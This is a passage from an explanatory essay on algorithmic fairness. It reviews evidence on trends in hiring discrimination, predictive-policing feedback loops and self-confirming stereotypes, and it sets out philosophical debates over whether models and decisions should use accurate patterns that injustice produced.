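P₁₉₈₅(hired | *x*, woman) < P₁₉₈₅(hired | *x*, man).

The claim about today is the same inequality with 2026 in place of 1985, and either can be true without the other. A model trained on the 1985 files estimates the chances as they were that year, and testing it on held-back files from 1985 can't show that those estimates are decades out of date. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the chance of a label, given the features, "concept drift".

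The claim about the model's own decisions concerns what will happen after the model replaces the managers. The law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) writes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that prediction can learn from the past because "absent intervention, the future will repeat it". Replacing the managers is an intervention, so the future may not repeat the past here.

### Predicting a selector and predicting a borrower

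A model trained on decision labels forecasts what the old managers would do. The firm is about to replace those managers, so it doesn't need that forecast. It can end the hiring gap between men and women immediately by correcting the model's scores. If it instead hires the applicants with the highest uncorrected scores, the gap continues, and the prediction that women are less likely to be hired comes true because the firm acted on it.

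A recruitment agency, by contrast, might want to predict decisions that other people will go on making, such as which candidates a client will accept. If the client is prejudiced, the prejudice will persist whatever software the agency buys, but the agency still chooses whether to go along with it.

Outcome labels often reflect conditions outside the model's control. Suppose a bank's records show that women repaid 85% of their loans and men with the same finances repaid 90%, because employers laid women off first in a recession. If employers still do this, the gap will probably persist after the bank switches to new lending software.

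But outcomes can depend on the decision too. If the bank responds to the lower prediction by charging women more interest, more of them may default. Similarly, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower death rate at the hospital that sent them straight to intensive care. That pattern was real at the time, but it would have stopped holding as soon as a model sent those patients home.

| Pattern in the records | Does it hold today? | Will it hold once the model decides? |
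|---|---|---|
| Managers hired fewer women than equally qualified men | Only if managers still do this | Only if the model carries it on |
| Women repaid less often because employers laid them off first | Only if employers still do this | Probably, since the bank doesn't control the employers |
| Pneumonia patients with asthma had few complications | Yes, while they go to intensive care | No, if the model sends them home |

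### Gender in hiring since the 1970s

Comparing audit studies from different decades shows roughly how employers' treatment of equally qualified men and women has changed.

*On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 audits of gender in hiring, with 361,645 applications sent between 1976 and 2020. In jobs associated with men and in mixed jobs, employers' preference for men shrank over the decades. From 2009 onward, employers no longer preferred men for these jobs and, if anything, slightly preferred women. In jobs associated with women, discrimination against men stayed about the same throughout. The researchers also asked 312 scientists and 499 members of the public to forecast the results. Both groups expected bias against women to fall, but they overestimated how much would remain.

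On this evidence, a model that learned to score women lower from 1985 engineering hires would probably be wrong about a typical engineering employer today, while a model trained on nursing hires from the same year might still be about right.

The trend is less certain than the number of applications suggests. Researchers in different decades tested different jobs in different countries, and those differences could explain part of the change. Audits also work only where employers respond to applications from strangers, so they reveal little about promotions or senior jobs filled through contacts.

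Later work supports the finding that discrimination against women is no longer the general rule, but it also shows how much an average can hide. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, analysed 37 American audits from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications, and found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall. What predicted the direction of bias was the share of women already in the occupation. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, had found the same gradient in more than 70 experiments from over 26 countries. (Many of the same audits appear in several of these meta-analyses, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.)

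If employers give men 20% more callbacks in one occupation and women 20% more in another, the average gap can be close to zero even though employers in both occupations discriminate. A firm that wants to know whether its old records are out of date therefore needs evidence about its own line of work. It may also need to look at smaller groups, because Park and Oh found that white women got more callbacks than white men in jobs dominated by women, but that Black women had no such advantage.

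Women's CVs may still reflect past discrimination after selectors have stopped marking women down. A woman whom employers turned away in 1995 still has fewer years of experience in 2026. This effect may last until her generation retires, even though the direct penalty can end with a change of manager.

### Race in hiring

By contrast, the evidence on race suggests that discrimination has persisted. Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, collected all 28 available American field experiments on hiring discrimination against African Americans or Latinos, covering 55,842 applications for 26,326 positions. In the 24 experiments carried out since 1989, white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified African Americans and 24% more than equally qualified Latinos.

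The gap between white and African American applicants did not change over 25 years. There was modest evidence of a decline for Latinos. Adjusting for the applicants' education and gender, the study method, the occupation and the local labour market made little difference. But with only 24 studies, a slow decline could have gone undetected.

*Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) extended the work to 90 experiments in the United States, Canada and four European countries. It measured discrimination by the ratio of white to minority callback rates, where 1.5 means a minority applicant must send 50% more applications to expect the same number of callbacks. Across all the experiments, the ratio rose by 0.01% a year, which is practically nothing. After adjustment for differences between the studies, the estimated rise was 0.37% a year, still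 statistically indistinguishable from zero. A rise of that size would make the ratio about 10% higher after 25 years, so the data do not rule out some worsening.

The flat average again combines different trends. Quillian and Lee found that discrimination fell in France, from a very high level to a high one, and rose in the Netherlands. It also rose against applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin between the 1990s and the 2000s. In *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023), Northwestern University's summary of the study, the researchers suggest that reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001 may explain this. Discrimination can also change quickly within one area. Quillian and Lee cite research by Gorzig and Rho which found that employers around Minneapolis discriminated more against Somali immigrants after the 2016 presidential election.

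Unlike studies that find a flat trend in Europe, Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021) report a significant fall in ethnic discrimination in European hiring, though no consistent recent change on the other grounds they studied. Quillian and Lee point out that this analysis covers only studies in English from 2005 to 2020, and doesn't separate countries or adjust for differences between studies. They also mention an earlier comparison of European experiments that found an increase after 2000. For Europe as a whole, the direction of change seems to depend on the period and the studies one includes.

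In the United States the gap was still there in 2020. *Do black lives matter to employers?* reports on applications sent to employers in Boston and Philadelphia from fictitious applicants with experience in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd that May, 24.5% of the white applicants and 17.9% of the Black applicants heard back. The ratio is 1.37, almost exactly the average Quillian and colleagues found for the previous 25 years.

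Most audits stop at the callback, but a firm's records usually show whom it hired. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) looked at 12 experiments that continued to the job offer. White and other majority applicants received 52% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 128% more offers. Among people who got a callback, majority applicants were therefore roughly 50% more likely to get an offer (2.28 / 1.52 = 1.5). The amount of this additional discrimination was unrelated to the amount at the callback stage, so a trend in callbacks is a poor guide to the trend in final decisions.

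### Why more decades of data may not help

More files from the same selectors only repeat their prejudice, as the extra ratings of job candidates did in Suresh and Guttag's example. Data from many periods can reduce the effect of a prejudice only if that prejudice was peculiar to one period.

If the selectors marked women down by 6 points in each of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, a model trained on all three decades learns a penalty of 6 points. If the penalty instead fell from 9 points to 6 and then to 3, with equally many files from each decade, the model still learns 6, which is twice the most recent penalty.

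Some training methods keep only relationships that hold equally in every period, on the theory that stable relationships are more likely to hold in future. These methods would discard the falling penalty but keep the constant one. The gap in callbacks between white and African American applicants was constant in this way from 1989 to 2015.

Data from a period or place where selectors did not discriminate would help. If one branch of the firm had treated women fairly, the model could learn that the penalty varies between branches. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether the model should copy the branch with a penalty of 6 or the branch with none.

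Giving more weight to recent files is a sensible remedy for a pattern that has faded. But if the firm has used a model since 2016, the recent decision labels are that model's output. A new model trained on them learns to reproduce the old model's decisions, including a penalty that no manager today applies, and the penalty appears current because it is in the recent labels.

A model can also keep applying an old penalty after selectors have stopped. In the earlier hiring example, deleting the sex column raised the weight of each year of experience from 1.5 to 2.25, because experience also indicated that an applicant was a man. If today's selectors no longer penalise women, the right weight is 1.5. A model trained on the old scores still uses 2.25, so it deducts 0.75 points too many for each missing year. This penalty is hard to recognise because anyone inspecting the model would see only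 that it values experience.

### When patrols produce the records

Decisions can keep a pattern in the data even if it was never true of the world. The best-known demonstrations concern predictive policing, which uses software to send patrols where past records suggest crime will happen.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a product then on sale to American police forces, to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Their estimates from a national health survey put drug users all over the city, but police had recorded most drug crime in a few poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

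They then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the records. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further above its forecasts for the rest of the city.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an urn of coloured balls, a standard model in probability theory. Suppose crime is equally common in the east and west of a town, so a patrol is just as likely to find one on either side, but police have recorded 20 crimes in the east and 10 in the west. They put 20 red balls in the urn for the east and 10 blue ones for the west. Each day they draw a ball, patrol the matching side and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

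The police go east two-thirds of the time, so on average two-thirds of the new balls they add are red. The expected share of red balls therefore stays at two-thirds. In any one town the share will wander before it settles, but it has no tendency to move towards the true figure of one-half. If crime is even slightly more common in the east, the patrols eventually go there almost every day.

The correction is to count a discovery less often where police go more often. Suppose police go to the east two-thirds of the time and to the west one-third. If they add a ball for only a third of the crimes they find in the east and two-thirds of those they find in the west, the expected numbers of new balls are equal, since 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 × 2/3. The police keep adjusting these fractions as the mix in the urn changes, and each area's share of the balls moves towards one-half. Ensign and colleagues found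 that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback but do not remove it without a correction like this.

Both studies are simulations that leave out the possibility that patrols deter crime. If patrols do deter crime, police would find fewer crimes in the places they visit most, which would weaken the loop.

### Self-confirming stereotypes

In those simulations, the police distort the records while crime itself stays the same. Economists have described a different loop, in which a belief about a group changes how its members behave until the belief is true. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Glenn Loury, among others. Employers use a visible trait as a sign of something they can't see, such as skill. People with that trait learn to expect this and adapt, often in ways that preserve or strengthen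 the original correlation.

An example shows how the loop can sustain itself even when two groups start identical. Employers want people who have trained for a job, but they can only judge this by a test, which 80% of trained applicants and 30% of untrained ones pass. They hire anyone who is more likely than not to have trained. Among both men and women, 10% will train because they enjoy it, and another 50% will train if it improves their chance of a job. The employers believe that 60% of the men and 10% of the women have trained.

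Employers expect 60 of 100 men to train. If 60 do, 48 trained men and 12 untrained men pass the test. A man who passes has an 80% chance of having trained, so employers hire him. A man who fails has only a 30% chance of having trained, so they don't hire him. Training therefore raises a man's chance of getting a job from 30% to 80%, and this leads 60 of the 100 men to train, the number employers expected.

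Of 100 women, 8 trained and 27 untrained ones pass. A woman who passes has a 23% chance of having trained, so employers reject women whether or not they pass. Because training can't get a woman hired, only the 10 who enjoy it train, and the employers' belief that few women train is correct too.

A model trained on accurate records of who had trained would estimate an 80% chance that a man who passes the test has trained, and a 23% chance for a woman who passes. Both estimates would be correct, and would stay so as long as employers acted on them. If all the employers began hiring women who pass, another 50 women in every 100 would train, and the next model would estimate 80% for women too. But the first employers to change would mostly hire women who had not trained (27 of every 35). And if only one firm changed, women might reasonably doubt that training was worthwhile. So the stereotype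 can last even if every employer wants it to disappear.

The example can't show how much of any real gap arises this way. The gradient that Galos and Coppock found would at least help keep existing patterns in place, because employers tend to favour men in the better-paid occupations where men already dominate. But their experiments measured employers' responses to fictitious applicants, so they could not show whether real applicants adapt.

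### Is being out of date enough of an objection?

The argument that a model should not learn historical discrimination because the world has changed holds only for patterns that have ended. If engineering employers no longer prefer men, a model that predicts that they do is simply wrong, and the firm can reject it as inaccurate without settling any moral question.

Many patterns of discrimination have not ended. A model that learned in 1990 how American employers respond to white and Black applicants would have been about as accurate in 2015. If being out of date were the only objection to that model, there would be nothing wrong with it, and the case against it would grow stronger only as employers discriminated less.

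Acting on the objection can even mean choosing the worse model. Discrimination against applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin rose in the 2000s, so a model trained on hiring decisions from the 1990s would probably have treated them better than one trained on the latest decisions. Updating the model would have made it better at predicting employers' decisions, but also more discriminatory against these applicants.

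St George's is an even clearer case, because its program was up to date. In 1982 it was reproducing the judgements of a panel whose gradings it had matched closely only three years before. The Commission for Racial Equality objected to the program's effect on applicants, not to the age of its data.

Someone who wants to avoid moral questions could make a better argument, that the school had no reason to predict its panel's decisions, even with an up-to-date model, because it was replacing the panel. This argument applies whether or not the pattern has ended. But it works only for decision labels, and only when whoever uses the model also controls the decision.

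It does not help when the outcome labels are accurate. Eidelson argues that a significant part of the gaps in what models predict for different groups probably comes from real differences produced by injustice, not just from distorted data. If employers still lay women off first, the bank that predicts lower repayment for women is right about its past and present borrowers, and will probably be right about its next ones.

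## Moral arguments about using accurate data shaped by injustice

Suppose women repay a bank's loans less often than men because employers laid women off first. The data behind the bank's prediction are accurate, but refusing women loans because of that prediction leaves them worse off again. Philosophers disagree about whether this history gives the bank a reason to lend to them anyway, and about what kind of reason it would be.

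### Two kinds of injustice in data

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways injustice affects data. "Accuracy-affecting" injustice makes the data wrong, as when prejudiced managers give women lower ratings than men who work equally well. "Nonaccuracy-affecting" injustice helps produce the facts that the data correctly describe. For example, children in a poor district may really know less at 18 because politicians unfairly underfunded their schools. The first kind covers label bias and selection bias that come from injustice rather than honest mistakes. The second is close to historical bias.

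Better measurement can fix only the first kind of injustice. Suppose the bank's clerks had wrongly recorded some women's late payments as defaults, so that women seemed to repay 80% of their loans. Correcting the files raises the figure to 85%, but men still repay 90%, and more careful record-keeping won't close that gap. Hellman expects the first kind to fade as data collection improves, and thinks the second has had too little attention.

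Better data can make things worse for victims. Suppose one woman in ten has suffered domestic abuse, and victims have a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year while other women have a 2 in 1,000 chance. A life insurer that doesn't know which women are victims has to charge every woman for the average risk, 2.2 in 1,000. Leaving aside costs and profit, that is £220 a year for £100,000 of cover. Once the insurer learns who the victims are, the accurate prices are £400 for them and £200 for other women.

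### The anti-compounding principle

Hellman argues that the insurer has a moral reason not to charge a victim, whom she calls Amy, the higher price. Her argument has four steps:

1. Someone wronged Amy, in this case by abusing her.
2. The insurer takes that wrong, or its immediate effects, as its reason for acting. It sets her price by her history of abuse.
3. The insurer's action makes the harm worse. The abuse now costs Amy money as well as her safety.
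4. An action that meets these conditions "compounds" the injustice. This counts against the action, though other reasons can outweigh it.

The second step is needed because people often make a victim's situation worse without being implicated in the original wrong. Eidelson recounts an example from Hellman's earlier paper, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). An entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new shop adds to the harm of the robbery, but it compounds the injustice only if the entrepreneur chose to open then *because* of the robbery or the trouble it caused.

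The fourth step makes the principle fairly modest. Hellman considers someone whose partner is abusive partly because other people abused the partner in the past. Leaving would add to the harm the partner has suffered, and she thinks this is a reason to hesitate, or to give the partner time to get help, but not a strong enough reason to stay.

In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough that the insurer should not charge her more. Charging all women £220 would add only £20 each for the nine in ten who have not been abused. But if a rival asks about abuse and offers £200 to women with no history of it, those women will switch. The first insurer is then left with the victims, collecting £220 from each and expecting to pay out £400. Hellman concludes that it may take a law to stop all insurers from charging victims more, and cites a 2015 count of 42 American states with at least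 some restrictions on the practice.

### The badly schooled applicant and the underpaid borrower

Most decisions use a person's victimhood less directly than Amy's insurer does. In Hellman's second case, Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills for the job. The employer has no interest in her school. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because the missing skills are an immediate effect of the bad schooling and the employer chose to select on them. The employer bears some responsibility, though less than the state.

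The employer also has good reasons to want skilled staff, so the principle's weight depends on the job and on what would happen if a less qualified person did it. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only applicants who fall just short. If the employer uses a test, the principle might lead it to choose Aliyah with 68 marks over someone with 70, but would hardly do so if she had 40. Hellman thinks this would explain the common intuition that employers should favour slightly less qualified applicants from groups with a history of disadvantage.

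In the third case, which involves machine learning, Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him as a Black man. A lender knows that judging applicants by income excludes many Black borrowers, so it looks for other features that predict repayment and chooses credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have shaped all of these too. Low pay makes it harder to keep up with bills, the stress of discrimination harms health, and men on low salaries are less likely to marry. If the lender refuses Darnell because of these features, it compounds the same injustice.

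Hellman concludes that a lender must explicitly direct its algorithm to find features that both predict repayment and reduce the disparity between groups. If such features exist, the requirement should lower accuracy only slightly. She takes a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the lender's predictions carry past injustice forward. This inference needs some care, since accuracy would also fall if the groups differed for reasons unrelated to injustice.

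A lender can seldom be sure why a particular person has a poor credit record. Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice gets weaker as injustice becomes a less likely explanation. She leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding plain misfortune. Her example is Brett, a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison. If his family's record predicts reoffending, a parole board that counts it against him adds to his bad luck, even if nobody has wronged him.

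The third step of the argument matters most for models because it depends on how the prediction is used. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies the principle to the hospital software that predicted costs. Giving Black patients less care because the health system had spent less on them compounded the original injustice. A model that predicted illness instead would not compound that injustice, because it would direct more care to them.

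### Eidelson's rival view

Eidelson agrees that acting on accurate predictions can be wrong, but he thinks it is wrong because of its consequences. He calls inequality "patterned" when resources, opportunities and status follow a socially important identity such as race or gender. A society with equally large inequalities that did not follow race would avoid several serious harms.

The self-confirming stereotypes described earlier are one such harm. Another is that setbacks accumulate in the same places, because Americans tend to live near and know people of their own race. When one person loses a job, friends and neighbours lose a contact who might have helped them find work. Stigma makes both problems worse, because the public is quicker to accept a stigmatised group's hardship as normal, or to punish it. Eidelson contrasts the American responses to crack cocaine in Black communities and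 to opioids in white ones.

On this view, the case for reducing the inequality would be just as strong if it had come about innocently but carried the same social meanings. The objection also applies to accurate predictions. Even an employer who knew exactly who would perform best would mostly choose people from advantaged groups, because disadvantage leaves people less prepared.

Imperfect predictions tend to give a disadvantaged group an even smaller share of jobs than perfect predictions would. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women would do a job well. With perfect predictions, an employer would hire from this group of 600, a third of whom are women. Now suppose that a model can identify good candidates only by their conventional careers, which 75% of the good men, 50% of the good women and nobody else have. It picks 300 men and 100 women, so women's share falls to a quarter.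 Eidelson expects a similar effect in general, because the most promising members of a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other high performers.

Unlike Hellman's view, his requires that departing from the predictions actually reduce the pattern. If a bank relaxes its mortgage rules and many of the new Black borrowers then lose their homes, the change may make the pattern worse. In that case, his argument would support the old rules, even though they produced a larger racial gap in lending.

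The two views also protect different people. Eidelson's example is a minimum height for prison guards, which excluded women far more often than men. Nobody wronged women by making them shorter, so Hellman's principle does not apply, but the rule did keep women out of a male occupation. A white boy from Aliyah's school has the same claim as she does under Hellman's principle, but he may have none under Eidelson's, because hiring him would do nothing to break up a racial pattern.

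Some people on the left doubt that inequality between racial groups is the right target. *The Currency of Racial Justice* (2025) calls racial equality "a strange focus for the left". One worry is that a society could equalise its racial groups by changing who is poor without reducing the number of poor people. Eidelson would have to answer that racial inequality does damage beyond that of poverty itself. His stereotype and stigma arguments support this, but how much damage it does is an empirical question.

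### Is compounding a separate wrong?

Eidelson doubts that Hellman has identified a distinct wrong at all. He thinks that other concerns explain why her examples are persuasive.

One consideration is that victims of injustice are badly off through no fault of their own. Many people think we should avoid making things worse for anyone in that position. This concern applies equally to victims of wrongdoing and victims of bad luck, whether or not the new burden is causally connected to the old one.

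Another argument concerns exploitation. An insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable seems comfortable with the abuse. Eidelson thinks people are troubled by this apparent acceptance, and he notes that it can arise without any earlier harm to the person affected. Suppose an employer rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because Black applicants are on average less qualified. She has suffered little racial injustice for the employer to add to, but the decision seems just as objectionable.

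Using a feature looks less exploitative when the feature would be useful even in a just world. In one of Hellman's 2018 examples, a state denies prisoners early release because they were abused as children, which predicts reoffending. In Eidelson's version, the state uses a personality test instead, and one prisoner fails it because childhood abuse has made him more violent. The state would care about violent tendencies even if nobody had ever abused a child. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

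This matters a lot for prediction, since most features models use are more like the personality test than like a record of abuse. Previous jobs would help predict performance in any society. But Eidelson's account also distinguishes between two models the bank might build. Sex predicts repayment there only because employers treated women unjustly, so a model that uses sex exploits that injustice. A recent job loss would predict default in any society, so on this account a model that uses it does not exploit injustice, even though more women lost their jobs.

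*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different difficulty by comparing two algorithms that direct police patrols. One uses historical crime data and the other processes video. Both send police to minority neighbourhoods because crime is more concentrated there, partly because of injustice. Hellman's argument therefore applies to both, which the paper presents as a problem for her argument. Hellman could reply that her principle gives only one reason among others. Both systems may compound injustice, but one may still be justified because it does more to protect residents.

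In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes replacing that duty with a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. He argues that this explains the same intuitions better.

The two views differ about Ben, another applicant, who lacks the same skills Aliyah does, but because illness kept him out of school. A fraudster also took his savings, an injustice as great as the one Aliyah suffered. For Hellman, rejecting Aliyah compounds an injustice and rejecting Ben does not, since his missing skills have nothing to do with the fraud. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's duty, the two have the same claim. An employer who follows Hellman therefore needs to know what caused each feature, while one who follows Lippert-Rasmussen needs to know who is unjustly worse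 off overall, and neither is easy to find out from an application form.

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the duty not to compound injustice has several versions, and that algorithms rarely breach some of them. He also argues that one can compound an injustice without disrespecting the victim, and that in such cases a different duty fully explains whatever is wrong.

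In reply to Eidelson, Hellman accepts that the harm of patterned inequality is an important reason not to entrench it, but denies that this harm fully explains people's unease about prediction. She still thinks individual decision-makers have their own reason not to compound injustice, whatever their actions express, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson answers that intuitions about cases are not the only evidence, because the principle behind them must also be plausible.

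The personality test is a hard case for Hellman on that point. If two prisoners are equally dangerous and equally unlucky, it is hard to see why the one whose bad luck began with a crime against him should be released first. But Eidelson's view has trouble explaining the individual's complaint. When the bank turns away a woman because employers laid her off unfairly, she is likely to feel that the bank has done something to *her*, and an explanation based on social patterns seems to miss this.

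### The case for keeping the pattern

Developers have good reasons to include accurate facts that injustice produced in a model. Ignoring those facts can hurt the people the developer wants to protect. In Eidelson's mortgage example, a bank relaxes rules that were based on sound predictions, and the borrowers it wanted to protect lose their homes.

Victims may also need others to take their disadvantage into account. Hellman mentions that women who leave an abusive partner are especially at risk of being killed. That risk is a reason for an insurer to ignore Amy's history, but a police force or shelter deciding whom to protect first would fail her by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black people as high-risk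 far more often than white people. This seems unfair if a high rating means prison, but not if it means access to helpful services.

These examples suggest keeping the prediction and changing what people do with it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, defend this approach as a general rule, arguing that a preference for fairness should not change how one estimates an outcome. A college that wants more Black students can set a different cut-off for Black applicants, but it should still predict every applicant's results as well as it can, using race if that improves the prediction. In their data on college admissions, including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

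Suppose that among applicants who score 70 on an entrance test, 60% of those from well-funded schools would graduate, compared with 70% of those from badly funded schools, because reaching 70 with poor teaching takes more ability. A model that can't distinguish the two groups gives them all the same prediction and underrates the applicants from badly funded schools.

The rule also applies when the better estimate is less favourable to a group. Suppose that 200 women apply to the bank. Half kept their jobs in the recession and have a 95% chance of repaying, and half lost them and have a 75% chance. For fairness, the bank has decided to lend to 100 of the women. If its model includes job losses, it can choose the 100 who kept their jobs and expect 5 defaults. If the developer has removed job losses because injustice shaped them, the bank can't tell which women kept their jobs, and it can expect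 15 defaults from the same number of loans.

### Replies to that case

For Hellman, it would matter which women get the loans. With the better model, the bank meets its target by lending only to women who kept their jobs. With the worse model, about 50 of the women who lost their jobs get a loan. Changing the cut-off for women as a group does a lot to address the pattern that concerns Eidelson, but it doesn't help the women whom the original injustice hurt most.

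The bank could still help them without distorting the estimate. It could lend to 50 women from each half and expect 15 defaults. That is as many as if it had chosen blindly, but the bank would now know which borrowers are likely to struggle and could offer them smaller loans or more time. Kleinberg and colleagues' advice therefore still holds, but only if the decision rule takes account of why someone's prediction is low, which a separate cut-off for women is too crude to do.

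Their advice also depends on having the right label. If managers lowered all women's ratings by the same amount, a lower cut-off for women would offset the difference. If they marked down only mothers, the lower cut-off would mainly help women without children, and the developer would have to correct the labels or the model itself.

Some people rejected on the basis of an accurate model would have succeeded. If the bank refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%, it refuses the 100 women who lost their jobs, though 75 of them would have repaid. Those 75 can't prove it, because their records look just like those of the other 25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", because disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes.

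The argument from accuracy also requires a model that works. Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that companies selling automated hiring tools have them audited for bias but, as far as he knows, have never let independent researchers test whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested a tool that scores video interviews, the same video scored much higher with a bookshelf added to the background. An employer can't defend group disparities in such a tool's scores as accurate.

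Sometimes there is no later decision to adjust. In the earlier example of an image search for "CEO", the search engine only shows people the results. Anyone who thinks that accurate results with few women reinforce a stereotype can address this only by changing the results.

### Can a true generalisation be a faulty belief?

All these arguments take the generalisation as given and are about what to do with it. Some philosophers, however, think a belief such as "women repay less often than men" can be faulty as a belief, even if the figures are right.

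In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) argues that the fault lies in how far people extend a statistic. People who believe a statistic also make an unspoken assumption about the circumstances in which it would hold. Munton calls this assumption the modal profile, and it can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate. A commuter may know that 95% of her trains run on time and still be wrong to rely on this during a strike. Similarly, the bank's figures show that women repaid less often while employers were laying them off first. A loan officer who expects the same of women with secure jobs projects an accurate statistic too far.

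This account has the advantage of treating statistics about women and statistics about trains alike, but it gives no grounds for objecting to correctly held beliefs. The loan officer could think "women repay less often *while employers lay them off first*", and would then be making no mistake. American employers' preference for white applicants lasted for 25 years, so someone who expected it to continue from one year to the next was right.

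In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2011), Sally Haslanger discusses statements such as "women are submissive", which give no number and no cause. Even where most women do behave submissively, the sentence invites listeners to think that women are naturally submissive, when the real explanation may be how society treats them. She argues that people may reasonably refuse to accept the sentence for this reason.

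One objection is that a speaker who cites a statistic about women can cancel the suggestion that it reflects their nature by adding the true cause. The fault would then lie in misleading wording, not in the belief. A prediction that a borrower has an 85% chance of repaying contains no claim about women's nature, but people who use the model may infer one, especially if they see only that being a woman lowers the score.

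Tamar Gendler, in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), argues that people in a racially unequal society must either ignore accurate generalisations about racial groups, and know less about their surroundings, or know them and work to suppress the associations they create. She describes how the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building were staff, so the generalisation behind her mistake was accurate.

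The story can also support a less gloomy conclusion. The club's attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so the woman had better evidence and overlooked it. If a generalisation tends to crowd out better evidence, people judge more accurately when they rely on it less, so avoiding it does not always mean losing accuracy. Gendler's dilemma is also about human minds, whereas a statistical model easily combines a uniform and a base rate if both are in its data.

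*The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020) suggests another diagnosis, that the mistake is to accept a claim without enough justification given the harm of being wrong. If nine out of ten Black men in a club are staff, one may be 90% confident that a particular Black man is staff. Treating this as settled requires more justification, because all the resulting insults would fall on Black members, since nobody makes this mistake about white ones. A bank that assigns a woman a 75% chance of repaying has not accepted that she will default, but if it refuses everyone below 80%, it treats her as though it had.

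### Removing the pattern from the model, the decision or neither

None of these writers defends leaving an unjust error in a model. They disagree about accurate patterns shaped by injustice, and most of their arguments are about decisions.

| View | Accurate pattern in the model | Accurate pattern in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Look for features that carry less injustice | Discount it, unless other reasons are stronger |
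| Eidelson | No objection to the estimate itself | Depart from it where this reduces patterned inequality |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | No objection to the estimate itself | Avoid further harm to people who are unjustly worse off |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Keep it | Adjust the cut-offs |
| Munton | Remove it where it will not hold | No separate objection |
| Fairness as matching the facts | Keep it | No separate objection |

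The last row describes a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Benjamin Eva. On this view, a group's average score should match its actual rate of the outcome, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport security, where putting everyone's bags through the same scanner seems fair although passengers pose different risks. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* also judges a prediction procedure by its accuracy, requiring equal predictive values across groups, but it adds separate requirements of justice for selecting people, which puts it closer to Kleinberg and colleagues.

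Hellman comes closest to arguing that the model should not learn the pattern. Yet she objects only to a lender refusing Darnell because he is a poor risk, not to the lender knowing that he is one. She recommends different features because lenders usually act on the score. The case for changing the model is therefore strongest when nobody exercises judgement after the model produces a score, as when a bank buys scores from another company and rejects everyone below a fixed number.

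Narayanan rejects the choice between the model and the decision because he thinks both distract from the institutions around them. In his view, companies use hiring software partly to avoid admitting that their hiring doesn't work, so making the software fair is "a bandage for a bandage". In Aliyah's case, fixing the institution would mean funding her school properly. That would remove the cause of the pattern, but too late to help her, and the employer reading her application still has to decide how much her missing skills should count.

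## Knowing about past discrimination and acting on it

A historian studying a firm's old hiring files needs to see the discrimination in them, but an employer who uses the same pattern to choose whom to hire discriminates again. So whether a model should learn the pattern depends on what its user wants to know and what they do with the answer.

### Five uses for one pattern

Suppose a firm's payroll for 1970 shows that men earned $8,000 on average and women $5,000. The men had ten years of experience and the women six, and each year added $300 to anyone's pay. The four-year difference accounts for $1,200 of the $3,000 gap. If the payroll leaves out nothing else that affected pay, the firm paid women the other $1,800 less because they were women.

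An economist who asks how much the firm's discrimination lowered women's pay is trying to estimate that $1,800. If she deletes the sex column, she cannot estimate it. If she first "corrects" the data by raising women's pay to that of equally experienced men, she will find no discrimination at a firm that practised it. Using the pattern for this purpose harms nobody, and ignoring it could harm women who are claiming back pay.

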